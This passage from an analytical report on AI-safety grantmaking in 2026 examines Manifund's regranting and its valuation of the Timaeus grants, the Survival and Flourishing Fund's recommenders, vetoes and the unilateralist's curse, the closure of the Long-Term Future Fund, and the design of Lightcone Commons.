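The funding of Timaeus shows more clearly how one regrantor follows another. In August 2023 Timaeus received $143,200, its first research funding, from Hubinger, Kidd, Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. The group planned to spend six months testing whether researchers could understand neural networks by watching how structure forms in them during training. Hubinger, who gave the most, had mentored the group's founder, Hoogland, at MATS. According to Manifund's own account of self-funded regranting, Weinberg and Kidd added money because of Hubinger's grant and endorsement, though Richardson treats the number of backers as further evidence that the proposal was good.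 Kidd, who ran MATS, may also have known Hoogland independently, but Weinberg's support mainly shows that Hubinger had persuaded her.

Followers can be useful even if they add no evidence, because they bring money and share a cost that one regrantor may not want to bear alone. Chen remembers a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Everyone thought both were obviously good, and each regrantor hoped that somebody else would pay. Regrantors had the same incentive to hold back as recommenders who share a favourite project in the S-process, but unlike the S-process, Manifund had no algorithm to make them take turns.

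### Did $143,000 become $7.6 million?

Timaeus later merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million in 2026 from Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy). Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) asks what the early regrants would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up and its donors had held shares. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK's AI Security Institute. To be cautious, Manifund credits Timaeus with only 20% of the grant, or $32 million. It then divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023:

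$32,000,000 ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

On this basis the $143,200 would have grown 53-fold to about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regrantors had spent in total. Manifund says it treats all the donations in a year as one funding round and assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself in every round.

Even if the regrants are treated as start-up investments, the calculation leaves out dilution. Each time a start-up sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of it. Suppose Timaeus sold a fifth of itself each year. The 2023 round would value it at about $3 million and the 2026 round at $160 million, which is indeed 53 times as much. But Timaeus also raised money in 2024 and 2025, so by the end of the 2026 round the first investors would have been diluted three times and would keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of their original portion. Their money would have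 grown 27-fold, and the regrants would be worth about $3.9 million, less than Manifund's total spending. The claim that one grant paid for the whole programme holds only if Timaeus sold less than about 12% of itself in each round.

The choice of 20% matters as much, and the merger doesn't establish which share is right. A share of 10% would halve the result, and a share of 50%, which would match the make-up of the founding team, would multiply it by 2.5.

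A more basic problem is that the calculation measures value by a later grant. A company's share price reflects the profits that buyers expect, whereas the $160 million is money that Coefficient is spending in the hope that Resolution will make AI safer. The calculation would still give $7.6 million if Resolution achieved nothing. Like the top-ups for speculators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it rewards early funders for predicting what a later funder will like.

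The later funders also did not judge Timaeus entirely independently. Hoogland says that public support from Manifund's regrantors probably played a significant role in winning money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. This is a benefit of publishing grants, but it also means that the first grant partly caused the later ones, so they are weaker evidence that the first was wise.

The early money's effect on timing is easier to defend. The 2023 Manifund proposal lists pending requests to two other funders, Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which later recommended money for Timaeus. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have got that funding anyway, but according to Hoogland, the regrants let the group start months earlier. A few months of research by a small team may be well worth $143,200, especially if time is short, as Manifund believes. Judging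 that would require looking at what the team learned. The team's closing report on a different grant, Manifund's *Final update and close-out* (2026), reviews each planned project. One line of work led to a position paper and a conference paper, and the team never carried out one of the others.

Manifund chose Timaeus as its example in 2026, when it already knew which of its early grantees had done best. Manifund replies that giving is hits-based, so a few successes can prove a programme's value. This is partly right, as long as the failures do no serious harm, but the argument then depends entirely on how one values the successes. A single success is also weak evidence about whether regrantors choose better than other funders. According to Manifund, Timaeus also got $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the autumn of 2023, a sum that seems to include Lightspeed's $29,400. By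 the same calculation, that money would have grown to about $24 million, roughly three times Manifund's result, through a process that Manifund considers slower.

Regrantors contributed to the other successes on Manifund's list to varying degrees. Staff asked Claude, an AI model, to rank all past grants and mostly followed its ranking. Apollo received $335,000 from three regrantors, but it already had $2 million from larger funders, and Manifund admits that this makes the grant less exciting. The $7,200 grant to Rob Long is a better example of a regrantor making a difference. Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, was not sure whether he should ask for support, and Becker paid for five weeks of his time so that he could do research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Becker's offer doesn't fully explain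 that, but no other funder seems to have been considering Long at the time.

### What Becker learned

Becker received $50,000 in 2023 and described the experience in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*. Because he was not an expert in any one area, he had expected his advantage to be his unusually large professional network. Of his eight grants, only one came from asking that network for recommendations, and only one, Long's, came from private knowledge he would have had without being a regrantor.

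He offers several guesses about why. Good leads may come from talking to people in person, which he did little of that year. A fraction of $50,000 is also too small to pay a talented person to start an organisation, which may be why nobody suggested that he fund one. And people asked for recommendations tend to name existing projects, not ones that somebody ought to start. The last two reasons would apply to most regrantors with small budgets, and they weaken the case that regrantors can find grant opportunities through their contacts without much effort.

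His other plan, which worked better, was to look for projects that other funders missed because they were small, politically awkward or run by people who did not know they could ask for money. Three of his grantees, including Long, applied only because he encouraged them. He gave the most, $17,550, to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. It then ran part-time on $35,000 a year, and he thought that most philanthropists were scared to fund work on China. He passed over some projects that excited him because regrantors with more expertise could judge them more easily, and those regrantors did fund them.

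Becker doubted his judgment at first and gained confidence when other people seemed to value it. Other regrantors endorsed his reasoning or deferred to it on four projects, and most of his grantees later received significant money from others. This is fairly weak evidence, for the same reason that the agreement on Timaeus was. If colleagues gave money because Becker had, their grants show that they trusted him, not that he was right. He also relies on other people's judgment. When he gave Lyptus $150,000 in 2026, he wrote that his opinion of the group was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues".

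Regranting made Becker more careful than giving his own money had. He felt responsible for whether a project happened, he did not want to look foolish in front of his peers, and nobody had told him in advance which projects were respectable. His earlier donations came to seem so thoughtless that he decided to stop giving automatically every month. He attributes his greater care more to these social pressures than to the larger sums, and the fear of looking foolish depends on a public record.

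He also worried about how well the model would scale. Each regrantor hears about only a few good opportunities and funds the best ones first, so early grants look unusually strong and later ones should be worse. Manifund uses a similar argument to support regranting, claiming that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. But the same reasoning counts against part of its plan for 2026. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 new ones $50,000 each. The larger budgets would reward good early grants by people who may already have used up their best ideas. Becker would expect better results from adding regrantors than from enlarging budgets, although the new regrantors would have no track record to judge them by.

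### Three regrantors and an open call

In the summer of 2026, three of Manifund's regrantors, Kidd, Leech and Abramovitch, reviewed applications for a new initiative called grantmaking.ai. It had $1 million from a donor, Anton Makiievskyi, and invited anyone working to reduce existential risk from AI to apply for $5,000 to $50,000. Manifund handled the payments.

The organisers wrote in *We're building grantmaking.ai* that large funders take months to decide and find small grants too costly to evaluate. They promised to decide within weeks and planned to publish applications, reviews and decisions. If the first round went well, they hoped to give away about $1 million a month.

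The round drew 581 applications. The organisers screened out 143, and reviewers endorsed 91. Manifund reports that 33 projects received funding, an acceptance rate of 5.7%, with an average grant of $30,303. Manifund's regrantors have given a similar amount, about $25,000 per project on average.

Regranting and open calls differ in how they find projects. A regrantor can fund someone who would never have applied, as Becker did with Long, but overlooks people outside their own circle. An open call can reach strangers, though the Future Fund's mostly turned up insiders, and hundreds of applications go unfunded. Kidd, Leech and Abramovitch have now made grants both ways, so someone could compare the projects they chose from their own contacts with those they chose from applications. This would test the value of finding projects through private contacts more directly than any single success can,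 but the 2026 projects are still too recent to compare.

Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, almost three times as many as received money. Funding them all at the average grant size would have cost about $2.8 million. These reviewers, at least, were short of money more than of projects they were willing to support. The organisers published a retrospective in August and had not announced a second round by November. Abramovitch, meanwhile, was leading another open call on Manifund, the $500,000 Falcon Fund, which aims to make decisions within a week.

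## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and the limits on delegated power

In its main 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63.13 million in grants, about twelve times what Manifund's regrantors had given in three years. But the recommenders' decisions were not final. The company that handles the fund's grants refused to process some of the recommended grants, and the funders withdrew another grant three days after announcing it.

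### Two funders and twelve recommenders

Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, joined Jaan Tallinn as a funder. Manifund's bulletin calls this the fund's first round with more than one funder, although the Future of Life Institute gave about $1.5 million through the same process in 2023.

Moskovitz's money accounts for most of the gap between the result and the organisers' estimates. In its call for applications, the Survival and Flourishing Fund named Tallinn as the only funder and gave estimates for the three tracks that add up to $14–28 million. Tallinn's share came to $34.10 million, close to the $34.33 million recommended to him a year earlier, and about $9.0 million of it consists of matching pledges. Moskovitz's share came to $29.03 million. The bulletin gives the figures for both shares, and the 115 entries in the fund's own list add up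 to the same amounts.

Tallinn's share alone exceeded the estimate. The same has happened in every main round since the second half of 2022, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its later results, so applicants could reasonably treat the estimates as a minimum.

The bulletin also divides the total by the judges who recommended it.

| Judges | Expected, 2026 | Recommended, 2026 | Average per recommender | Recommended, 2025 |
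|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (6) | $10–20 million | $13.49 million | $2.2 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track (3) | $2–4 million | $31.22 million | $10.4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track (3) | $2–4 million | $8.02 million | $2.7 million | $1.80 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none given | $10.40 million | – | $3.58 million |

The Freedom Track's total is nearly eight times the top of its estimate. But its recommenders had already directed more than three times the same estimate in 2025, and the organisers reused that estimate for 2026.

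The $31.22 million mainly reflects how far the two funders were willing to follow three people's recommendations. It does not mean that half the money went to projects about freedom, because recommenders on any track can support any eligible application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund said that in the 2025 round they had done so often enough to make the distinction between tracks less meaningful.

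Tallinn and Moskovitz seem to have disagreed about which recommenders to follow. Both used the same twelve recommenders' valuations of projects, but each funder could decide how much of his money each recommender would direct. All 115 grants include some of Tallinn's money, and 45 include nobody else's. Many of the other 70 are split very unevenly. Dovetail, a research group, was to receive $19,000 from Tallinn and $1 million from Moskovitz, while Oath Technologies was to receive $2.73 million from Tallinn and $243,000 from Moskovitz.

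The funders' manual changes and the way the software splits a shared grant may explain some of these differences. But if most of the differences come from the funders' curves for recommenders, then two experienced donors reached quite different opinions of the same judges. That would be some evidence against the idea that judges are easier to assess than projects.

### What the Synthetic Mean Recommender computes

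About a sixth of the money went through the Synthetic Mean Recommender, an artificial judge that the fund added in 2024. It directed as much as the average Freedom Track recommender and more than four times as much as the average Main Track recommender.

Its value for a project is the average of the twelve recommenders' curves, weighted under the 2025 definition to give each person equal influence. Let v₁(x) be the first recommender's weighted value for the next dollar when the project has already received x dollars, and so on up to v₁₂(x). The artificial judge's value for that dollar is:

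m(x) = [v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v₁₂(x)] ÷ 12

It then spends a budget of its own on whichever project has the highest m, taking turns with the human recommenders.

Suppose one recommender values the first dollar to project E at 0.9 and the other eleven value it at 0, while all twelve value the first dollar to project F at 0.3. E's average is 0.075 and F's is 0.3. The recommender who favors E can still fund it from her own budget, but the Synthetic Mean Recommender funds F first and would give E nothing until F's average fell below 0.075. Four of the twelve would have to value E at 0.9 for its average to match F's starting value. The twelve may give F nothing from their own budgets, as with project D in the earlier example.

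The 2025 results include a case much like F. The recommenders on the three tracks together gave FAR AI $243,000, and the Synthetic Mean Recommender added $676,000. FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism together received 42% of the money the Synthetic Mean Recommender directed that year.

Averaging appeals to a funder who cannot tell which recommender has the best judgment. He can give money to all of them without ranking them, and if their mistakes are independent, some of those mistakes will cancel out. He still depends on whoever selected the twelve recommenders, and averaging does not protect him from a bias they share.

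Averaging also works poorly when few of the judges have looked at a project. Suppose only three of the twelve have time to study an application, and all three value its first dollar at 0.8. If the software treats the other nine as valuing it at 0, the application's average is 0.2, which puts it behind F. The average would then depend on how many judges read the application as well as what they thought of it.

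### Nine minutes for each application

Recommenders had very little time to read each application in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, describes the round after serving as a recommender for the fourth time. More than 200 applications remained after the speculators had filtered them, and the fund asked each recommender for a nominal 30 hours. That allows nine minutes per application, before subtracting time for meetings. Twelve recommenders working 30 hours each would have directed about $175,000 per hour of work.

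Mowshowitz has always put in more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more. He knew the process well and had evaluated many of the applicants before this round, but he still felt very short of time. Even with extensive notes, he could not keep track of so many applications. Some of the pressure came from the procedure, which now included a preliminary evaluation stage. Recommenders had to return to every application several times, often for small tasks spread over the round, and he thought much of this work was unproductive.

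Mowshowitz also had difficulty with the numbers, because a recommender must combine many conflicting considerations into one figure, the value of the next dollar. He did not know how to avoid this.

But he thought the applicants were much better than in earlier years, and he would gladly have directed far more money to his choices than the round had to give. In 2021, none of the recommenders could find enough good projects to spend the whole budget, but by 2026 it was harder to find time to judge projects than to find good ones.

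The recommenders' efforts to attract applicants added to their workload. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026), by a Main Track recommender, urged readers to apply before the April deadline and summed up the philosophy as "Let a thousand flowers bloom." A broad appeal reaches people who know no regrantor or speculator, which somewhat reduces the bias towards insiders. But for each extra application that passes the speculators, recommenders have a few minutes less for the others.

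About half of the applications received a recommendation, so recommenders mostly had to decide how much to give. The recommended totals ranged from $4,000 to $3.68 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, with 18 grants below $50,000. Nine minutes may be enough to judge that a project deserves some funding, but it is much less adequate for the comparisons the S-process depends on, such as whether a project's tenth $100,000 would be worth more than the same amount given elsewhere.

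Mowshowitz also mentions a critical post by someone he calls Zack, probably *SFF is very suboptimal*. He thought its specific criticisms were valid but still viewed the process positively overall.

#### AI tools

Software relieved some of the strain. Mowshowitz says the tools available in 2026, including AI tools, helped a lot. He adds that improvements made during the round were already producing large gains and that many easy gains remained. One tool checked a recommender's notes on an application against seven features common to the most useful notes from earlier rounds, and suggested improvements. The fund's team meant this as advice, but at least one recommender seems to have thought it was a required way to evaluate proposals.

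Better notes help colleagues challenge a recommender's reasoning, but they may also make it harder for a funder to tell recommenders apart. Goldman counts fluency as weak evidence of expertise, and a tool that improves everyone's notes weakens that evidence further. A recommender who spent nine minutes on an application could produce notes that look as thorough as those of one who spent two hours.

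#### Theme rounds

The fund also tried dividing the work by subject. In 2026 it opened three theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, and expected to give $2–4 million in each. Each theme has its own recommenders, who have relevant backgrounds and are the only people who read its applications. In the main round, twelve people had to cover subjects ranging from mathematics to journalism. Comparing the two methods would be useful, but the fund had published no theme-round results by 1 November. It expected to announce them by the end of that month.

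### Who could refuse a grant

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) runs the process and arranges the grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps make, and so claims the right to object to a grant and decline to handle it. It is most likely to do so when it believes the risks outweigh the benefits.

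SFC used this right in 2026. On 9 September its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that SFC had not facilitated some of the grants Evaluators recommended, and that the process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". Manifund's bulletin quotes his statement but does not give the number of grants affected. SFC says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

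These two conditions require different kinds of judgment. A funder or its agent needs no expertise in AI to refuse to support advocates of violence. Collins and colleagues would place this refusal on the political side of a decision, which experts have no special right to settle. Judging whether a campaign would coarsen public debate requires predicting its effects, and informed people can disagree about them. SFC evidently did not rule out protest groups altogether, since the final list includes about $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems.

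The Centre for Effective Altruism and Manifund's staff could also refuse grants their delegates recommended, but on grounds such as legality and scope. SFC went further and refused grants whose harms it expected to exceed their benefits, repeating the assessment the funders had asked the recommenders to make.

#### The Advisory Organizations Panel

SFC sought help with the disputed cases from outside organisations that it had worked with or recommended for funding. It asked them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants. They could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, and add comments. Nine organisations took part, and four of them agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

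The panel's opinions did not bind SFC, but SFC had at first told speculators and recommenders that the panel would vote to approve or veto grants. Ashkie took responsibility for this mistake, which SFC attributes to internal confusion about the panel's role. The mistake matters because recommenders have less reason to spend their limited time investigating a project if they expect outsiders to veto it.

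SFC usually tells speculators and recommenders how many of the panel's opinions on a grant were positive and how many negative. Only SFC staff and the funders see which organisation gave which opinion. This lets members speak freely about groups they may work with, but recommenders cannot check whether a negative opinion came from knowledge, rivalry or a difference in values.

Some panel members may have been rivals of the organisations they gave opinions on. Three of the four named members received recommendations in the same round: $1.04 million for the Foundation for American Innovation, $875,000 for FAR AI and $492,000 for the Center for AI Safety. SFC wanted organisations active in the same areas as the disputed grants because they would know most about them, but working in the same areas also made some of them likely competitors for the money. Nothing published suggests that any member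 used its opinion to hurt a competitor. However, recommenders had to declare their conflicts of interest to one another, and SFC's description of the panel mentions no such rule for its members.

#### The withdrawal from John Wentworth

The funders themselves stopped another grant, to John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. The fund announced its recommendations on 30 September and publicly withdrew his on 3 October, saying it had since learned of public statements by him that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a speculation grant, and the funders would not pay the remainder.

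A year earlier, recommenders on two tracks and the Synthetic Mean Recommender had together recommended $258,000 for his research. The fund attributed the withdrawal to his statements and did not mention the quality of the research, so the decision did not contradict the recommenders on the question they were best placed to answer. Funders are entitled to decide whom they support. But the case shows that applicants cannot rely on a recommendation, even a published one, until the money arrives.

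### Vetoes and the unilateralist's curse

The S-process remains open to the unilateralist's curse because one enthusiast is enough to fund a project, which leaves the decision to whoever most overestimates the project's value. Auctions produce a similar effect, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth.

The danger grows with the number of people who can act. If each recommender has a one-in-ten chance of mistaking a harmful project for an excellent one, as in the earlier example, going from six recommenders to twelve raises the chance that at least one makes this mistake from 47% to 72%.

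A veto is the obvious remedy, but its effect depends on who holds it. Suppose each of the twelve also has a one-in-ten chance of mistaking a good project for a harmful one. The table compares five rules. The fourth uses a separate gatekeeper, who has the same error rates as each of the twelve.

| Rule | Chance of funding a harmful project | Chance of funding a good project |
|---|---|---|
| One supporter is enough | 72% | almost 100% |
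| At least two must support it | 34% | almost 100% |
| Any one of the twelve can veto it | almost 0% | 28% |
| One supporter is enough, but a gatekeeper can veto it | 7% | 90% |
| At least seven must support it | almost 0% | almost 100% |

Giving everybody a veto reverses the curse. Whoever errs most toward pessimism now decides, and the twelve block a good project as often as they would have funded a harmful one under the first rule. This supports the objection that vetoes bring back the caution that delegation was meant to remove. With twelve vetoes, an applicant would do best to avoid alarming anyone.

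A single gatekeeper, which is roughly what SFC became, does much better. It blocks nine-tenths of the harmful grants and a tenth of the good ones. A simple majority does better still, which seems to suggest the fund should go back to an ordinary committee.

Majority voting does so well here because of the assumption that all twelve recommenders can judge the project equally well. A majority would reject a brilliant proposal that only one recommender could understand, which the S-process exists largely to prevent. Perhaps, too, only one recommender knows enough biology to see that a proposed method would help someone make a dangerous virus. A majority would miss that danger. If her colleagues were keen, her objection would barely lower the Synthetic Mean Recommender's value, because she can lower her own value only to zero.

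The argument for a veto is therefore strongest where a project could do severe, irreversible harm that few people can recognise. It is weak where the worst likely outcome is a wasted grant, because the loss is then limited to the money spent. Work on dangerous viruses clearly belongs in the first category. A campaign that might coarsen public debate is harder to place, since the damage could spread to other groups in the field but would probably be gradual and open to dispute.

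The example also makes the gatekeeper look too reliable, because it treats the gatekeeper's errors as random. An organisation with settled opinions makes the same error repeatedly. If SFC overestimates the harm done by angry campaigns, it will refuse nearly all the good ones, rather than the one in ten assumed in the example. If a recommender has a similar bias, the funders can follow somebody else, but they have no such alternative for the grants that SFC handles.

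Its incentives also favour refusal. People will blame SFC for a harmful grant it helped to make, but few will hear of a good project it turned down. Applicants who expect this will make their proposals safer, as Mowshowitz saw them do in 2021, when the process had no such veto.

A refusal by SFC also doesn't necessarily stop a project. Tallinn has sometimes funded work outside the S-process, and he and Moskovitz both took part in the first round of Lightcone Commons, which opened in the summer of 2026 and lets no participant block another's grant. If one funder refuses a harmful project and another accepts it, the unilateralist's curse still applies, but among funders instead of recommenders.

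SFC expects to refuse more grants if AI causes more disorder in the coming years, and to consult its panel more often. Publishing its grounds for refusal before a round opens could keep recommenders from spending part of their nominal 30 hours on applications that SFC would never process.

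## The Long-Term Future Fund closes and Lightcone Commons opens, 2026

Limits on what a host organisation will pay for also helped end the Long-Term Future Fund. In August 2026 Caleb Parikh announced that he and the other managers were stepping back and that the fund would close. EA Funds opened a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, with a full-time head. Oliver Habryka, one of the outgoing managers, had launched Lightcone Commons a month earlier. Donors on this platform can choose among many judges. The old fund's managers decided to spend most of its remaining money there.

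### Why the managers closed the fund

Parikh gave his own reasons for closing the fund and warned that the other managers might disagree with some of them. The simplest was that all the managers had other work they thought more valuable. His example was Habryka's platform, which he hoped would start or speed up many ambitious projects. In 2017 few funders were making grants in AI safety, but by 2026 others had large programmes for technical research, policy and people changing careers, and Parikh was regularly advising new funders.

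The fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), also bore legal and reputational risks. The grants that most excited Parikh, such as payments to individuals or companies and work close to policy advocacy, often created the most legal risk. They took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself considering only what CEA could handle. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to keep working under it.

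Donors can easily miss this drawback, because there is no refusal to notice when a manager learns which grants cause trouble and stops proposing them. By contrast, CEA's refusal of a grant in 2019 left a public record.

Parikh decided against handing the fund's name to new managers because the fund's record mostly reflected "particular people's judgement", so a new team would have started with a reputation it had not earned. He thought a new name would push donors and applicants to judge the new team by its own results.

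If Parikh is right, a donor who gives to a fund because of its name may be relying on a reputation earned by people who have since left. The Long-Term Future Fund had already changed hands once under the same name in 2018. A donor who admired Nick Beckstead's grants and kept giving would soon have been funding the committee's quite different choices. By Parikh's reasoning, the fund should perhaps have changed its name then.

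Goldman's advice to check an expert's past record works only if the donor can tell whose record it is. Donors could match grants to managers while the managers signed their write-ups, but this became much harder once the managers stopped writing them. Before giving to a long-established fund, a donor should at least ask who chose the grants she admires and whether the same people will allocate her money.

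The old name had some value because people with an early-stage project knew where to apply without an introduction. Parikh wanted the new fund to offer the same. The old fund's reputation could also survive the change of name, since Manifund's bulletin lists the new fund as "formerly LTFF" and gives the old fund's 2025 grants in the same row.

About $3.7 million remained. According to the bulletin, roughly $2.8 million of it would go to existing applicants and other projects within the old fund's scope, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The old managers, whom donors had trusted with this money, kept the final say over how it was spent. Lightcone waived its fees on the contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

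The other $0.9 million was a seed grant to the Transformative AI Fund, so it could start making grants before raising its own money. This fits less well with Parikh's argument about names, because it gave donors' money to a team they had not chosen and that had no track record as a team, although Parikh stayed on as an adviser.

### The Transformative AI Fund's full-time staff

The Long-Term Future Fund relied on practitioners who made grants in their spare time, while the new fund uses full-time staff. Its head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and had worked on AI in venture capital and finance. EA Funds also advertised for a second full-time employee, who would spend more than 80% of their time on grants. In Collins and Evans's terms, such a team probably has mostly interactional expertise.

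Parikh and the new team disagree about what is scarce. He doubts that a shortage of evaluators' hours is the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thinks the field has a greater need to notice important considerations that others underrate and to act on them decisively. In his view, this takes deep views of the kind he doubts full-time grantmakers develop.

The new team thinks the field is short of organisations. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what philanthropists intend to give. At that scale, philanthropists would have more money than good places to spend it. New organisations need founders, and many people will not give up a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot project happens.

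The fund therefore plans to make grants typically below $150,000 and to reply quickly and reliably. The new team also looks to EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund as a model, and attributes that fund's recent success mainly to its head going full-time and hiring good staff.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Parikh agrees that dedicated staff help when a fund inside CEA has to process many small grants, which is most of what the new fund intends to do. One full-time grantmaker who spends 80% of a 40-hour week on grants works on them for 32 hours, slightly more than the 30 hours from five managers who each spend six. But the five managers have a wider range of contacts and research backgrounds. The full-time grantmaker can promptly answer a student who needs $15,000, though she may still have to ask someone like the old managers whether the student's idea is any good.

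The fund was still not replying quickly by November. It gave a response time of six to eight weeks and warned on its application form that waits could be longer. The old fund's median response time in 2022 and early 2023 was shorter, although a measured median is not strictly comparable to a stated range. Lundin's team had asked for patience during the first few months, and because it had only one full-time employee, it had had little chance to show what full-time staff could do.

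The team promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026 and asked people to judge the fund by its reports. On 1 November, according to Manifund, the team had not yet published one, and EA Funds' public database contained none of the fund's grants. The database also had no third-quarter grants from EA Funds' other funds, so the missing entries are weak evidence of how active the new fund had been.

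### From Lightspeed Grants to Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons had a predecessor, Lightspeed Grants, which tried to make grants faster. Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs, opened it in 2023 with Jaan Tallinn as the main funder. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, about five evaluators read the applications. Lightcone and the funders chose them for their general reasoning ability and for networks that included applicants and referees. The organisers aimed to decide within 60 days. One reader saw little difference from the Survival and Flourishing Fund except speed, since the main funder and the method were much the same.

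Lightcone Commons offers a version of the method to many funders at once. It is open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year (*Lightcone Commons*, Habryka, 2026). Funders commit nothing in advance and can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations before deciding whether to take part.

A funder can let the platform's evaluators direct her money, bring her own evaluator, choose projects herself, or mix these approaches. The software donor with $500,000 might let two of the platform's evaluators direct $300,000, follow the advice of a friend in machine learning on $150,000, and give the last $50,000 to a policy institute she has picked.

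Everyone enters a funding order, which serves the same purpose as the marginal value functions in the S-process. Funders can place evaluators as well as projects in their orders.

When two funders want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one would fund a project up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. If their budgets are equal, the first pays $50,000 and the second $100,000. If the second funder's budget is three times the first's, the first pays $25,000 and the second $125,000. Evaluators who support the same project split its cost in the same way.

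The rule addresses a problem that Manifund's regrantors also faced. Lightcone Commons explains that donors want to be last to fund a project because someone else may pay for it, whereas investors want to be first into a good company because they get more of it for their money. A fixed split makes each funder's share predictable, but a funder can still save money by holding back. In the last example, the first funder could save $25,000 by leaving the project out of her order, since the second would then pay the full $150,000.

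Mowshowitz, an evaluator in the first round, thinks nobody can game the system without it being obvious. Funders and evaluators can see one another's orders by default, which makes gaming easier to spot. But evaluators may ignore applications outside their areas of interest, so a project they leave out for strategic reasons may look like one they never considered.

#### Fewer duties for evaluators

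One of the main changes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund is that evaluators may ignore applications. They don't have to skim every application or attend meetings, and applicants no longer need a speculation grant to be considered on equal terms. Mowshowitz, who had found 200 applications unmanageable, planned to ignore most of those outside his core areas. This suits evaluators with narrow expertise, but no evaluator has to read any particular application.

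The first screening then matters more. Lightcone's staff give each application several ratings from one to five stars, tag its subject and add a score from Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote the text. A commenter asked whether the staff's own criteria would determine where much of the money goes. They could, because an evaluator with a long list may use the ratings to decide where to start, and funders choose their evaluators but not the staff who do the screening.

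Lightcone Commons has no special tracks of its own, but a funder can invite applications on one subject. Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, sponsors an entry point called *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. Anyone who applies there also enters the standard round.

#### Grants between rounds

For projects that need money sooner, a funder can give budgets to direct grantors, who resemble the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators. Suppose a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates the project $40,000. The first $10,000 refills the grantor's budget, and the project gets the other $30,000. If the round allocates the project nothing, the grantor's budget stays smaller unless the funder tops it up.

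The funder also chooses whether to review each of these grants herself, have Lightcone's staff go through a short checklist, or let the money go out as soon as possible. Habryka's eventual goal is for most successful applicants to receive some funding within two weeks of applying.

#### No vetoes

No funder or evaluator can block a grant that another funder wants to make. Habryka hopes people who disagree strongly will still share the cost of what they all support. Lightcone can refuse to pay a grant through its own charity or company, but the funder can then pay the recipient directly. An evaluator who thinks a project is dangerous can only try to persuade funders not to support it. The platform therefore remains open to the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful project goes ahead because one funder misjudges it.

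Large funders may still have informal influence. The round ends only when every funder has approved their own final allocation, and any funder can leave before then. In July, funders had tentatively offered about $24 million, including $10 million from Tallinn, conditional on others supplying another $10 million. A funder who provides about two-fifths of the money cannot veto a grant, but the others would have to take seriously a threat to leave. There is no published evidence that any funder has made such a threat.

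### Ten hours to choose evaluators, fifty to choose projects

Habryka recommends that a funder who does not already trust any of the evaluators set aside about 10 hours to choose among them. He recommends about 50 hours for choosing projects directly. These are rules of thumb from an experienced grantmaker, and he gives no data on how well funders choose in either case.

By November fifteen evaluators were confirmed, so a funder who spent 10 hours on them would have 40 minutes for each. She could use that time to read a few of an evaluator's assessments or watch part of a debate. If she watched two evaluators argue about the same project, she could apply Goldman's indirect test of whether one expert can answer another's objections.

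Habryka also suggests reading evaluators' other writing to understand their worldviews. This helps a funder find someone who shares her priorities, and she can judge that without technical knowledge. It helps much less in judging whether the evaluator is right about an interpretability method. Past grants would be better evidence, and several evaluators have years of them, but following up even ten could take most of the 10 hours.

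A donor would still be a novice after spending 50 hours on applications. Habryka tells new evaluators to expect at least 60 to 80 hours of work in their first round, and he recruits them for their expertise. With 200 applications, as in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, the donor would have 15 minutes for each. She may well do better by spending 10 hours assessing evaluators, but only if that is enough time to find a good one.

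The price she pays for each hour saved depends on how much she gives, because evaluators receive a fee of 2% of the money they direct. If she gives $1 million, the fee is $20,000, or $500 for each of the 40 hours saved. If she gives $50,000, the fee is $1,000, or $25 an hour, which is cheap for a busy professional.

A funder who brings an evaluator she already trusts may need only two or three hours, not counting the time she has spent getting to know the evaluator. She could also be handing her giving to a relative or old friend who may be a poor judge of projects, an arrangement that Habryka criticises. She could still do this on Lightcone Commons, but she could compare that person's choices with other people's.

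### Paying evaluators by the money they direct

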